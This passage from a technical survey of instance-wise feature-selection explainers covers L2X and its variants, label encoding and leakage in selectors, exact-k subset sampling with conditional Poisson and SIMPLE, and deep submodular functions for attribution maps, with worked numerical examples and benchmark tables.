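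Milder violations are common. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) notes that submodularity also fails for some jointly Gaussian variables. If the label is the sum of two independent features and some noise, all with unit variance, either feature alone provides 0.29 bits of information about the label, but 0.5 bits once the other is known. Conditional independence is a reasonable assumption when the label produces the features, as when one disease causes several separate symptoms. In the Gaussian example, the features produce the label, and learning the label makes them dependent. A classifier also computes its output from its features, so there is little reason to expect conditional independence to hold for L2X. If it holds approximately, diminishing returns hold up to a small additive error, a case that *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate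 Submodular Maximization* (2022) analyses.

Under conditional independence, mutual information is monotone and submodular, but the score L2X uses for a single input can still be neither. L2X chooses a subset for each input, so the relevant score is the average of log P(Y | x_S) for that input alone. Suppose the two noisy copies disagree on an input. With both visible, each label has probability 1/2, and the average log-probability is −1 bit. It is also −1 bit with both hidden. With only one visible, the estimate is 0.9 for one label and 0.1 for the other, and the average falls to −1.74 bits. Revealing the second copy therefore changes the score by −0.74 bits if the first is hidden and by +0.74 bits if the first is already visible.

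L2X doesn't use greedy search, so none of this stops it from working. It adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent, which can in principle find two features that are useful only as a pair. But it has no approximation guarantee, because the training problem is not convex, the objective is only a bound, and the soft mask is an approximation.

### What L2X selected

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four synthetic problems in which they knew the relevant features. They trained a small neural network on each problem and compared how highly L2X, LIME, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and three gradient-based methods ranked the relevant features on 10,000 inputs. One problem is a smooth version of exclusive-or, where two features are informative only together, so greedy selection by mutual information would not favor either as its first choice. L2X tied with SHAP and the gradient-based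 method DeepLIFT for the best result on this problem. It beat all the other methods on two other problems, and every method was close to optimal on the last one.

One of its two wins was on a "switch" problem, in which the sign of one feature decides which four of the others determine the label. This win is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test could not detect an explainer that ignored the switch. The measure was the median rank of the five relevant features, which is 3 whenever the other four take the first four places, even if the switch comes last.

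Chen and colleagues introduced post-hoc accuracy for real data, where the relevant features are unknown. It is the share of test inputs for which the original classifier predicts the same class when the unselected features are set to zero. Unlike the insertion score, it uses a single subset size and records only whether the top class stays the same. They also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to guess the sentiment of 500 film reviews from the selected text alone.

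| Classifier | Selection | Post-hoc accuracy | Workers' agreement with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, convolutional network | 10 words | over 90% | 84.4% |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 1 sentence | 84–85% | 77.4% |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | not tested |

People who read whole reviews are 83.3 per cent accurate, so ten words seem to be as useful to them as the full text. However, Chen and colleagues put a review in neither class if its selected words seemed neutral. If they left these reviews out of the accuracy figure, the 84.4 per cent for ten words applies only to reviews whose selected words seemed positive or negative.

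All three tasks have two classes, so guessing is right about half the time. The paper doesn't report how competing methods did on them. Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, later compared L2X with other methods on a similar review classifier, using ten words per review. Post-hoc accuracy was 89.2 per cent for L2X, 89.8 for LIME and 87.3 for multiplying each input by its gradient. With 25 pixels of a handwritten 3 or 8, the gradient method reached 99.5 per cent and L2X 91.4. L2X's advantage over LIME on the reviews was speed, at about 0.0001 seconds per explanation compared with 0.03.

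Liang and colleagues also removed the ten words that L2X selected and classified the remaining text. The prediction stayed the same for 83 per cent of reviews. Sentiment is spread over a whole review, so ten words can be enough for a prediction without being necessary for it.

### Variants

The fixed subset size is awkward when some inputs need more features than others. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019) let the size vary in *INVASE*. Their selector network gives each feature a probability of inclusion and samples each one independently, and the objective subtracts a penalty λ for every selected feature. Ordinary gradients can't pass through the sampling step, so they train the selector with an actor-critic method from reinforcement learning, which samples selections and makes those that score well more likely. A predictor network scores the selections, and a third network, which takes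 all the features as input, provides a baseline that makes the gradient estimates less noisy.

Experiments in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) show the benefit. On synthetic data where either three or five features were relevant, 22 per cent of the features L2X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE. INVASE users still have to choose λ, whose effect on the size of an explanation is harder to predict than that of k.

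Other variants deal with relations between features. A second copy of the same evidence adds no mutual information, so L2X may pick arbitrarily among equivalent features. *Instance-wise Feature Grouping* (Masoomi and colleagues, 2020) instead learns groups of redundant features for each input and selects whole groups. L2X and INVASE sample features with independent noise. In 2023, Peng, Fang and Li used a Gaussian copula, a standard way to join separate distributions into a dependent one, to correlate this noise so that the sampling can reflect dependence between features.

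Two further methods change the objective. Liang and colleagues maximise I(X_S; Y) minus the mutual information between the label and the unselected features. This favours subsets that are informative and leave little information about the label in the other features, much as two-sided scores do for image regions. Panda and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, look for the subset with the greatest causal effect on the classifier's output, measured by relative entropy distance. Under certain assumptions, this measure equals a conditional mutual information between the subset and the output. If the condition is the rest of the input, it is the information about the output that is lost when the selected features are hidden. They report sparser selections that cover the salient objects in an image, and evaluate them with post-hoc accuracy and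 a measure of average causal effect.

*An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) combines a trained selector with LIME's idea. The selector determines which masked copies of an input to generate, and a second network produces a linear surrogate that predicts the classifier's output for every class on those copies.

### Selectors that encode the answer

The main objection to these methods, and to using accuracy to test them, is that the selector processes the whole input. It can predict the label itself and encode that label in its choice of features, regardless of what those features contain.

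In the exclusive-or example, the selector can reveal the label through its choice of which bit to show. Each bit is coded as −1 or 1, a hidden bit is replaced by 0, and the selector can show only one bit. If it shows the first bit when the label is 1 and the second when the label is 0, the approximating network can predict the label correctly every time by checking which position is not hidden. The visible bit's value alone carries no information about the label, since it is −1 half the time for either label, but the value and position together carry the full 1 bit.

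The L2X objective rewards this behaviour. Its derivation treats P(Y | x_S) as the probability of the label given the selected values. But the approximating network's input also shows which features the explainer selected, so the network learns the probability given both the values and the selection. Liang and colleagues pointed this out in 2020 and called it a combinatorial shortcut.

Jethani and colleagues prove that a selector trained jointly with its predictor selects at most one feature at the optimum if the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises every selected feature. They also prove that joint training favours leaving out what they call control-flow features, such as the switch in the L2X experiment. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. When troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is the best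 guide to a patient's risk, and when it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. A selector can use troponin to choose the right image but leave it out of the selected features.

They demonstrated the first problem on handwritten digits. For each method, they used the smallest selection that kept accuracy within five percentage points of that of a network given every pixel. For L2X this was a single pixel, from which its predictor classified 96 per cent of the digits correctly. To check such results, they trained a network called EVAL-X to predict the label from random subsets of pixels. Each pixel is included with probability 1/2 regardless of the image, so the mask cannot encode the label.

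| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Under EVAL-X, the L2X selections are barely better than guessing. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. It trains the predictor on random subsets of features, exactly as EVAL-X does, and uses that predictor to train the selector. Because the predictor never learns from the selector's choices, the two networks can't learn to use the choice of features as a code for the prediction.

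REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because it optimises nearly the same quantity that EVAL-X measures. Nearly empty images are also very rare in EVAL-X's training, where about half of the 784 pixels are visible each time, so its predictions from single pixels are extrapolations. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because no single pixel identifies a digit. An experiment with chest X-rays provides more independent support for REAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 images by whether they contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57.

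The 96 per cent is the accuracy of a predictor that learned alongside the selector. Post-hoc accuracy is measured with the original classifier, which has had no chance to learn a code. Liang and colleagues tested how much this matters. They gave their explainer the classifier's predicted label as an extra input, which makes encoding easy, and removed the part of their objective that discourages it. A new network trained on the selected words then recovered the classifier's label for 99.3 per cent of film reviews, while the original classifier did so for only 78.3 per cent. When given the words that the explainer had *not* selected, the original classifier recovered the label for 97.6 per cent of reviews.

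Post-hoc accuracy is therefore harder to inflate than the accuracy of a retrained predictor, but it can still be inflated. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, describe reviews that mention both a film and the reviewer's day. If the film was "not great" and the day was "terrible", an explainer can use the first phrase to identify a bad review, then select "terrible" because it signals a bad review more strongly. The original classifier would probably label "terrible" on its own as negative, so this explanation would count as correct under post-hoc accuracy.

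### Definitions of encoding and leakage

Puli and colleagues define an explanation as encoding if, given the selected values, the label still depends on the explainer's choice of those features. In their example, the label copies one of two bits, a or b, with 90 per cent reliability, and a third bit, c, decides which. An explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. The value of a alone predicts the label with 70 per cent accuracy. Knowing that the explainer chose to show a raises this to 90 per cent, because the choice reveals c.

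By this standard, EVAL-X only partly guards against encoding. Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but a limit on the explanation's size can make that score unattainable. If only one of the three bits may be shown, the encoding explainer is among the best under EVAL-X. REAL-X has the same weakness. Jethani and colleagues found that it always selected the switch on their synthetic data, where the number of features could vary. But when Puli and colleagues restricted it to one feature, it followed the encoding pattern on at least 80 per cent of inputs in one simulated test. It also did so on every image in a test where a coloured patch decided which of two animal photographs set the label.

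Their alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts from the EVAL-X score a penalty proportional to how much the selection itself reveals. With a large enough penalty, every explanation that doesn't encode ranks above every one that does. Even an explainer that always shows the same useless patch then outranks one that shows good evidence but leaks slightly. Puli and colleagues also used the score on explanations from Llama 3, a large language model. They asked the model to judge short reviews and select every word it had relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. On more than 70 per cent of the data, the model selected the adjective that described the film but not the closing sentence that determined which adjective that was.

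In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) set a stricter requirement, that a selection reveal nothing about the label or the hidden features beyond what the selected values reveal. They prove that this holds exactly when the probability of selecting a subset depends only on the values in that subset. They also calculate the highest accuracy that any selector can reach without leakage on a problem with ten binary features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceed this limit, so all three leak.

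Under this condition, a selector that may show only one feature has to ignore the input if every combination of feature values is possible. Oosterhuis and colleagues therefore propose a method that makes its first choice without using the input and bases each later choice on the features already revealed. On small pictures of clothing, the method was more accurate with six patches than one fixed selection for all images was with ten.

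Greedy search over the regions of a photograph also fails this test, because the region it selects depends on the contents of all the regions it rejects. It also usually starts from the class that the model predicts for the full image. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) examine explanation methods that target a class in this way. They find that an evaluator can predict the label better from a few selected features than from all of them, and attribute most of the improvement to leakage. But greedy search scores regions with the original classifier, which has not learned from the search to infer the label from which regions are selected. If the search returns two regions with a high response for "bird", those regions do produce that response under the chosen mask.

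## 2019–2025: sampling exactly k features, and conditional Poisson sampling

Selectors such as L2X learn by gradient descent, which is hard to apply when the output is a subset. Suppose a selector gives each of n features a weight and keeps the k features with the largest weights. A small change in one weight almost always leaves the same k features selected, so the prediction stays the same and the gradient is zero.

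Random sampling avoids this problem. If the selector draws k features with probabilities that depend on the weights, the average loss over all possible draws changes smoothly with the weights. Computing that average exactly requires evaluating the loss on every k-subset, and there are usually far too many, so training has to estimate the gradient from a few draws. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several distributions over k-subsets and several ways to estimate the gradient.

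### Soft draws

The usual way to draw a single feature is the Gumbel-max trick, which adds independent Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each weight and picks the feature with the largest total. Each feature is then picked with probability proportional to its weight. Picking the maximum still blocks the gradient, so the Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a softmax, which divides a total of 1 among the features and gives the largest share to the feature with the largest total. A temperature t controls how uneven the division is. A low temperature nearly selects a single feature but makes the gradients noisy, while a high temperature makes them steadier but trains the network on fractional masks that differ from the 0-or-1 masks used later.

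L2X makes k independent draws of this kind and gives each feature the largest value it received in any of them. Two draws can pick the same feature. With weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1 and k = 2, this happens a third of the time, and it becomes more common as the selector puts more weight on one feature. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019) gives the example of a six-word film review, "read the book forget the movie". L2X could select up to ten words, enough for the whole review, but it dropped some of them, and the sentiment classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52.

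Xie and Ermon instead add the noise to each feature's score once and take the k features with the largest totals. This is equivalent to drawing features one after another without replacement, each time in proportion to the remaining weights. With k = 2 and weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the feature with weight 3 is drawn first with probability 1/2 and second with probability 1/2 × 3/5, so it is in the pair 80 per cent of the time. To let gradients through, they apply a softmax k times in a row. After each round they lower every feature's score according to how much of it that round selected, and they sum the k outputs to get the soft mask.

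The gradient is still biased, because it is the gradient of the soft mask and not of a hard choice of k features. Xie and Ermon prove that the mask keeps the features in the order of their noisy scores when t ≥ 1, but below 1 the order can reverse. In their example with two features, k = 2 and t = 0.4, the lower-scoring feature gets 1.05 and the higher-scoring one gets 0.95. Large subsets are also slow to sample, because each softmax depends on the one before and the k rounds can't run in parallel. Time and memory both grow with n times k.

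On film reviews, changing only L2X's sampling step raised post-hoc accuracy, the share of inputs whose predicted class is unchanged by masking, from 90.7 to 91.7 per cent for ten words and from 82.9 to 83.2 per cent for one sentence. Avoiding duplicates cannot explain the second gain, because L2X makes only one draw when it selects one sentence. After training, both methods return the k features with the largest weights, so duplicates can hurt L2X only by affecting the weights it learns.

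### Conditional Poisson sampling

Another distribution over k-subsets comes from sampling design, the part of statistics that deals with drawing survey samples. Give each feature i a coin whose odds of heads are w_i, so that it lands heads with probability w_i/(1 + w_i). Flip all the coins and select the features that come up heads. This is Poisson sampling, and the number of selected features varies. Conditional Poisson sampling, as *Conditional Poisson Stochastic Beam Search* (2021) describes it, rejects every outcome that doesn't have exactly k heads. The probability of a k-subset S is then

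P(S) = (product of w_i over all i in S) / Z,

where the normaliser Z is the sum of such products over all k-subsets.

If four features have odds 3, 1, 1 and 1, and k = 2, the three pairs that contain the first feature each have a product of 3 and the other three pairs each have a product of 1, so Z = 9 + 3 = 12. The first feature's inclusion probability is 9/12 = 0.75. Each of the others belongs to one pair with a product of 3 and two with a product of 1, so its inclusion probability is 5/12, or about 0.42. The four probabilities must sum to k, and they do. Conditioning lowers the probabilities of the last three features from the 0.5 given by their coins. Sampling without replacement with the same weights would give the first feature a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.75.

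The sum in Z has as many terms as there are k-subsets, but a short recursion computes it. Let a(i, j) be the sum of the products over all subsets of j features from the first i. Such a subset either leaves out feature i or combines it with j − 1 earlier features, so

a(i, j) = a(i − 1, j) + w_i · a(i − 1, j − 1),

starting from a(0, 0) = 1 and a(0, j) = 0 for j > 0. For the example this gives:

| Features considered | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 |
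|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| First two | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| First three | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All four | 1 | 6 | 12 |

The last entry is Z. The same table can be used to draw exact samples. The sampler goes through the features from last to first and, when j places are still free at feature i, includes that feature with probability w_i · a(i − 1, j − 1)/a(i, j). It therefore includes the fourth feature with probability 5/12. If it leaves out the fourth, it includes the third with probability 4/7, and if it leaves out both, it includes the first two. The pair of the first two features therefore has probability 7/12 × 3/7 = 3/12, which matches the formula for P(S).

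Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *SIMPLE*, prove that filling the table takes a number of steps proportional to nk, and that drawing each sample then takes about n more steps. For four of 49 patches, nk is 196. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) uses a similar dynamic program to sample subsets of neurons inside a network. *Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions* (2025) gives a version for at most k features, with a running time of the same order. In the example, this version would use the last row of the table to choose a size of 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/19, 6/19 and 12/19, and then draw a subset of that size.

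### Letting the size vary around k

Pervez, Lippe and Gavves (2023), in *Scalable Subset Sampling with Neural Conditional Poisson Networks*, brought conditional Poisson sampling into trained selectors as an alternative to top-k methods. They wanted a sampler that could handle large subsets, and they relaxed the size of the subset instead of the mask. Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour (2025), in *SFESS*, describe the main changes. With the coin flips of the underlying design filled in, a training step looks like this:

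1. The selector network reads the input and gives each feature its own coin.
2. The sampler flips the coins and accepts subsets that are slightly smaller or larger than k.
3. The predictor reads the input through the resulting mask, in which every entry is exactly 0 or 1.
4. An approximate gradient passes back through the sampling step. The best-known approximation of this kind, the straight-through estimator, treats sampling as if it simply copied its input.

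The mask is therefore discrete, as it will be after training, while the subset size and the gradient are approximate.

Loosening the size requirement makes many more flips usable. In the example with four features, the coins give exactly two heads 37.5 per cent of the time, but between one and three heads 87.5 per cent of the time. If the coins give 700 heads on average, the standard deviation of the count is at most about 26. With that spread, a flip of all the coins gives exactly 700 heads about 1.5 per cent of the time and between 650 and 750 heads about 94 per cent of the time.

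Independence also keeps the parallel running time from growing with k, because a graphics processor can flip all n coins at once, whether the target is 10 features or 700. The relaxed top-k method needs 700 softmaxes in sequence for the larger target.

The same relaxation makes k learnable. An exact subset size is a whole number and has no gradient, but the average number of heads can take any value between 0 and n and changes smoothly with the odds. *Differentiable Top-k* (Wijk, 2026) builds a separate operation on this idea, which solves for a single number that makes the inclusion probabilities sum to k and is differentiable in both the scores and k. In the example, multiplying all the odds by about 0.77 gives coin probabilities of 0.70, 0.43, 0.43 and 0.43, which sum to 2 apart from rounding. Raising k to 2.1 would add about 0.02 to the first probability and 0.03 to each of the others.

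Pervez, Lippe and Gavves report that their method is more accurate, efficient and scalable than existing ones on three kinds of task, including model explanation. Their code, *nn-subset-sampling*, comes with trained selectors for two explanation experiments. The first explains a classifier for 20 Newsgroups, a collection of discussion posts on twenty topics. Its selector learns the subset size, which averages 50 words, and reaches a post-hoc accuracy of just over 68 per cent with a correction to the inclusion probabilities, or slightly less without it. The second explains an image classifier for STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The classifier is about 75 per cent accurate, and the post-hoc accuracy with masks of size 700 is about 60 per cent.

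Both results are far above guessing, but the selected features fail to reproduce the label for about a third of the posts and two fifths of the photographs. The image figure may also be too high. The masked photographs are classified by another model, trained to reproduce the original model's predictions. If it is trained together with the selector, as in L2X, the selector can encode the label in its choice of positions.

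The evidence on scale is clearer. The code also includes the relaxed top-k method of Xie and Ermon as a baseline. According to the documentation, this baseline may run out of memory on STL-10 with a subset size of 700 and batches of 128 images, and needs a subset size of about 100 and batches of about 32 to work. The documentation gives no baseline accuracies to compare with the 68 and 60 per cent.

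### Estimating the gradient for exactly k features

Two other estimators keep the subset size fixed and use the conditional Poisson distribution itself. Only one of them needs gradients from the predictor.

The simpler idea is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. Let z_i be 1 if the sampled subset S contains feature i and 0 otherwise, let π_i be the inclusion probability of that feature, and let f(S) be the score to maximise. For conditional Poisson sampling, the derivative of log P(S) with respect to log w_i is z_i − π_i, so the derivative of the average score is

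the average of f(S) · (z_i − π_i) over random draws of S.

Each draw therefore raises the weights of the features it contains and lowers the others, in proportion to its score. The estimate is correct on average, and it doesn't require differentiating f, so it works even if the classifier is a black box. Its drawback is high variance. Adding 100 to every score makes each estimate much noisier, even though it doesn't change which subset is best.

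SIMPLE, the method of Ahmed and colleagues, uses the predictor's gradient instead. It draws an exact k-subset and feeds the hard mask to the predictor. On the way back, it replaces the missing derivative of the mask with the derivative of the inclusion probabilities, which comes from the normaliser:

π_i = ∂ log Z / ∂ log w_i.

This is because the terms of Z that contain w_i are exactly the products for subsets that contain feature i. In the example, the terms for the first feature add up to 9 of the total of 12. Differentiating the recursion once gives all the inclusion probabilities, and differentiating again shows how they depend on each other. If log w_1 rises by a small amount ε, π_1 rises by about 0.19ε and the other three each fall by about 0.06ε.

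This substitution gives the correct average gradient when the score is linear in the mask entries, but it is biased when features interact. Suppose the score is z_1 · z_2, so that the first two features count only when both are visible. In the example, the true derivative of the average score is 0.063 for log w_1 and 0.146 for log w_2, while SIMPLE's estimates average 0.031 and 0.156. Both weights still move in the right direction, but the first moves at about half the correct rate.

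Ahmed and colleagues measured the bias and variance of gradient estimators on a toy problem of sampling five of ten elements. There are only 252 possible subsets, so they could calculate the true gradient. The score-function estimator had no bias but high variance, and the relaxed top-k method had both bias and variance. I-MLE, which takes the k largest noisy scores and estimates the inclusion probabilities from such samples, had low variance but very high bias. SIMPLE's gradients were the closest to the true gradient on average.

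The toy problem favours SIMPLE, however, because its loss has no interactions between elements, and such interactions are the main source of SIMPLE's bias. The loss is the squared distance between the mask and a fixed target vector. When every mask entry is 0 or 1, this equals a constant plus a fixed amount for each selected element, so the loss is modular.

Wijk and colleagues returned to the score-function estimator, which earlier papers had dismissed because of its high variance. They draw several subsets, 32 in most experiments, and subtract from each subset's score the average score of the others, so a constant added to every score cancels out. Drawing 32 subsets requires 32 evaluations of the predictor per step, but the total running time rose only slightly on their hardware.

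They compute the normaliser with a Fourier transform instead of the recursion. The transform takes about n log n steps, but their pseudocode first multiplies n factors at each of n + 1 points, so the total work grows as n².

Their samples are only approximately conditional Poisson because, for speed, they add Gumbel noise and take the k largest totals. They acknowledge that this introduces some bias. The size of the error depends on what the noise is added to. In the four-feature example, the first feature should be included 75 per cent of the time. Adding the noise to the log odds includes it 80 per cent of the time, while adding it to the logarithms of the coin probabilities, as the paper's pseudocode does, includes it 62 per cent of the time. Ahmed and colleagues' exact sampler would remove this error, but it requires filling the table.

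The new estimator needed variance reduction to perform well in the experiments. One task was to choose 30 of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit from which a network could reconstruct the whole image. The reconstruction loss was 0.154 for the new estimator, 0.160 for SIMPLE, 0.168 for relaxed top-k and 0.214 for the new estimator without variance reduction. SIMPLE was usually better when the subsets formed the internal code of an autoencoder. On a nearest-neighbour task, the new estimator, SIMPLE and relaxed top-k were within 0.004 of each other in accuracy. None of these tasks involves explaining a classifier, and the benchmarks don't include Pervez and colleagues' method.

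| Method | Mask during training | Bias of the gradient | Needs the predictor's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed top-k | Soft, total of k | Unbiased for soft masks, biased for hard ones | Yes |
| Neural conditional Poisson | Hard, about k features | Biased | Yes |
| SIMPLE | Hard, exactly k features | Biased | Yes |
| Score function | Hard, exactly k features | Unbiased if the sampling is exact | No |

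SIMPLE's recursion takes nk steps, but parallel hardware narrows the speed gap between it and Pervez and colleagues' method. Splitting the features into halves and combining the results reduces the sequential steps to about log n times log k for the normaliser and log n for sampling, compared with about k times log n for the relaxed top-k method. For k = 700, log k is below 10, so a method whose running time doesn't depend on k has only a modest advantage.

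### Results on beer reviews

Ahmed and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison on an explanation-style task. They used BeerAdvocate, a collection of beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, aroma, palate and taste. For each aspect, a selector chose ten words from a review and a predictor estimated the rating from them. Annotations in the test reviews mark the words that best describe each rating, and precision is the share of selected words that are marked. Each cell below gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100, and then the precision.

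| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 10.70; 30.0% | 6.68; 26.7% | 6.70; 50.4% | 6.92; 32.2% |
| Relaxed top-k | 2.48; 52.9% | 2.67; 44.4% | 2.94; 39.2% | 2.18; 42.0% |
| I-MLE | 2.51; 65.5% | 2.71; 48.0% | 2.96; 40.7% | 2.38; 41.4% |
| SIMPLE | 2.35; 66.8% | 2.23; 47.2% | 2.68; 44.8% | 2.11; 42.3% |

All three newer methods had less than half of L2X's error on every aspect. The differences among the three were much smaller, and several were within the variation between training runs. L2X had the highest precision on palate, but with a standard deviation of nearly 14 points. The ranking also depends on k. With 15 words for aroma, SIMPLE had a higher error than relaxed top-k (3.20 against 2.52) but much higher precision (53 against 38 per cent).

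These results measure how well a selector and predictor can learn users' ratings together. There is no separate, fixed model to explain, so the results don't show that the selected words drove an existing classifier's decision. Joint training also lets the selector encode the rating in its choice of words. Precision gives some protection against this, because a code made of irrelevant words would score badly, but it compares the selection with human judgement, not with the model.

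### Search without diminishing returns

Like submodular selection, these methods search for a k-subset with a high score. They do not assume diminishing returns, and they give no bound on how far the selected subset's score may fall below the best one. The exactness results of Ahmed and colleagues concern the sampling distribution and hold for any score.

Dropping the assumption can help. In the earlier example, greedy search picks the background and finishes at 0.1, although the eye and the beak together score 0.6. When all features start with equal odds, the exact gradient of the average score is about +0.06 for the eye and the beak and −0.11 for the background, so gradient ascent moves towards the right pair. The gradient compares the average score of subsets that contain a feature with the average of those that don't, and some of the random subsets contain both the eye and the beak.

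The signal weakens quickly as the number of regions grows. When five of 30 regions are drawn with equal odds, only 2.3 per cent of draws include both regions of the pair. An estimator that uses a few draws per step may go a long time without sampling the pair, and a predictor that is still being trained adds further noise.

The sampling distribution has its own limits. A general distribution over subsets of four patches out of 49 has 211,875 free parameters, while conditional Poisson sampling and the distribution of Xie and Ermon each have 48. Ahmed and colleagues note that their method, like most others, treats the selected items as independent apart from their number. For any four features, the product formula implies

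P({1, 2}) · P({3, 4}) = P({1, 3}) · P({2, 4}).

A selector that gives substantial probability to both "eye and beak" and "wing and tail" must therefore also sample mixed pairs such as "eye and wing", even if these are useless. Training can still concentrate the probability on any one pair. The logarithm of P(S) is modular because it is the sum of the log-odds of the features in S minus a constant, so the most probable subset is always the k features with the largest odds.

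## 2021–2023: removing redundancy from attribution maps

Trained selectors return a subset directly. With an attribution map, users who want a short explanation take the k highest-scoring regions. These can be a poor subset, because each region's score doesn't depend on which other regions are selected.

A variant of the earlier example with a reflected beak shows the problem in numbers. The photograph has three regions: the beak b, a reflection r that carries nearly the same evidence, and the wing w, which is weaker but distinct. The response for "bird" is as follows:

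| Visible regions | b | r | w | b, r | b, w | r, w | b, r, w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

If each region is scored by the model's response to it alone, the top two are the beak and its reflection, which together give only 0.52, while the beak and the wing would give 0.70. Shapley values lead to the same poor pair, with 0.26 each for the beak and its reflection and 0.20 for the wing. Hiding one region at a time from the full photograph underrates both the beak and its reflection. Each makes up for the loss of the other, so both score 0.02, and a user who wants a single region gets the wing, even though the beak alone produces a higher response.

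Two methods from this period aim to remove redundancy from attribution maps. One learns a submodular function from existing maps and scores each pixel by its marginal gain. The other recomputes the map each time it selects features.

### Deep submodular functions

The first method needs a family of functions that are flexible enough to learn and always submodular. Bilmes and Bai (2017), in *Deep Submodular Functions*, describe such a family. Its simplest members have one layer:

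f(A) = φ_1(m_1(A)) + φ_2(m_2(A)) + …

Each m_u(A) is a sum of fixed non-negative weights, one for each element of A, and each φ_u is an increasing concave function, such as the square root. In one of their examples, the elements are pictures of shapes, and f adds the square roots of the numbers of squares, triangles and circles. Each additional square adds less than the one before, so a set of nine squares scores 3, while a set with three of each shape scores about 5.2.

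This form guarantees submodularity. Adding an element x to A raises m_u by the same amount whatever A contains. Because the weights are non-negative, m_u(A) can only rise as A grows, so adding x to a larger set starts from a higher point. A concave function flattens out, so the same increase yields a smaller gain there. Summing several such functions preserves diminishing returns.

A deep submodular function feeds these sums into further layers of the same kind. The result is still submodular because, as A grows, adding x increases each inner sum by less and each sum starts from a higher value, and both effects reduce the gain of the outer concave function. The extra layers let one feature reduce the value of another. For example, if a second square root is applied to the sum of the terms for squares and triangles, having a square reduces the gain from adding a triangle but not from adding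 a circle. Bilmes and Bai prove that each added layer makes it possible to represent functions that no shallower network of this type can, although no depth is enough to represent all submodular functions.

The result is a neural network with non-negative weights and concave activations, so standard training software can fit it. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary classifiers, because they also have negative weights.

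### Learning from existing maps

Manupriya, Menta and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Attribution Methods by Learning Submodular Functions*, fit a separate deep submodular function to each image. Their method, SEA-NN, starts from maps by several existing methods, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It also turns each map H_i into several binary maps H_ij, which mark only the pixels above a threshold. It then chooses non-negative weights for the function f to minimise

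(λ/2)·‖weights‖² + λ_1 · Σ_i [f(H*) − f(H_i)] + λ_2 · Σ_ij max{0, δ + max f(A) − f(H_ij)}.

H* is a map that gives every pixel a score of 1, so f(H*) is the highest value f can take. The second term therefore pushes f to level off once its input includes the pixels that the existing maps emphasise. In the third term, the inner maximum is over all sets A with at most as many pixels as H_ij, so this term favours functions that score the top pixels of each map above the other such sets by a small margin δ.

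Finding the best A is a subset-selection problem. The function f is monotone and submodular by construction, so greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value. One run per training step is enough for all the thresholds.

After training, SEA-NN computes the final map:

1. Start with an empty set A.
2. Find the pixel with the largest marginal gain f(x | A), and make that gain its score. Any pixels that tie with it get the same score.
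3. Add one of the tied pixels to A and drop the others from the search.
4. Repeat until no remaining pixel has a positive gain.

For the photograph above, suppose the learned function is √(b + 0.95r) + 0.6w, where each letter is 1 if its region is in the set and 0 otherwise. Alone, the beak, reflection and wing would score 1, 0.97 and 0.6. The algorithm picks the beak first, which lowers the reflection's gain to 0.40, so it picks the wing second. If the beak and reflection had equal weights, they would tie and both score 1, so the procedure discounts near-duplicates but not exact ones.

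The example also assumes that f puts the beak and its reflection under the same square root, but little in training encourages this. The objective depends only on the existing maps, so training never uses the classifier's response to a masked image. If two pixels score high in every map, training can't distinguish whether the classifier uses them as copies or as separate evidence.

The published training settings may make this worse. Manupriya and colleagues start with every weight equal to 1. All units in a layer then compute the same value and receive the same updates, so they stay identical unless something else, such as random bias terms, makes them differ. If they stay identical, the whole network reduces to a concave function of one weighted sum. The pixel with the largest weight then has the largest gain whichever pixels are already selected, so the algorithm ranks pixels by weight.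 With √(b + 0.95r + 0.36w), for example, the reflection's gain after the beak is 0.40 and the wing's is 0.17, so the two copies still come first.

The submodularity of f is therefore a property of how f models the maps. Like the guarantee for submodular pick, it would hold even if every map were wrong. The classifier may behave quite differently, in ways that a monotone submodular function cannot represent. As Chen and colleagues point out, network responses can contain complementary evidence, whose gain increases when other evidence is present, and distractors, whose gain is negative.

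### Results for SEA-NN

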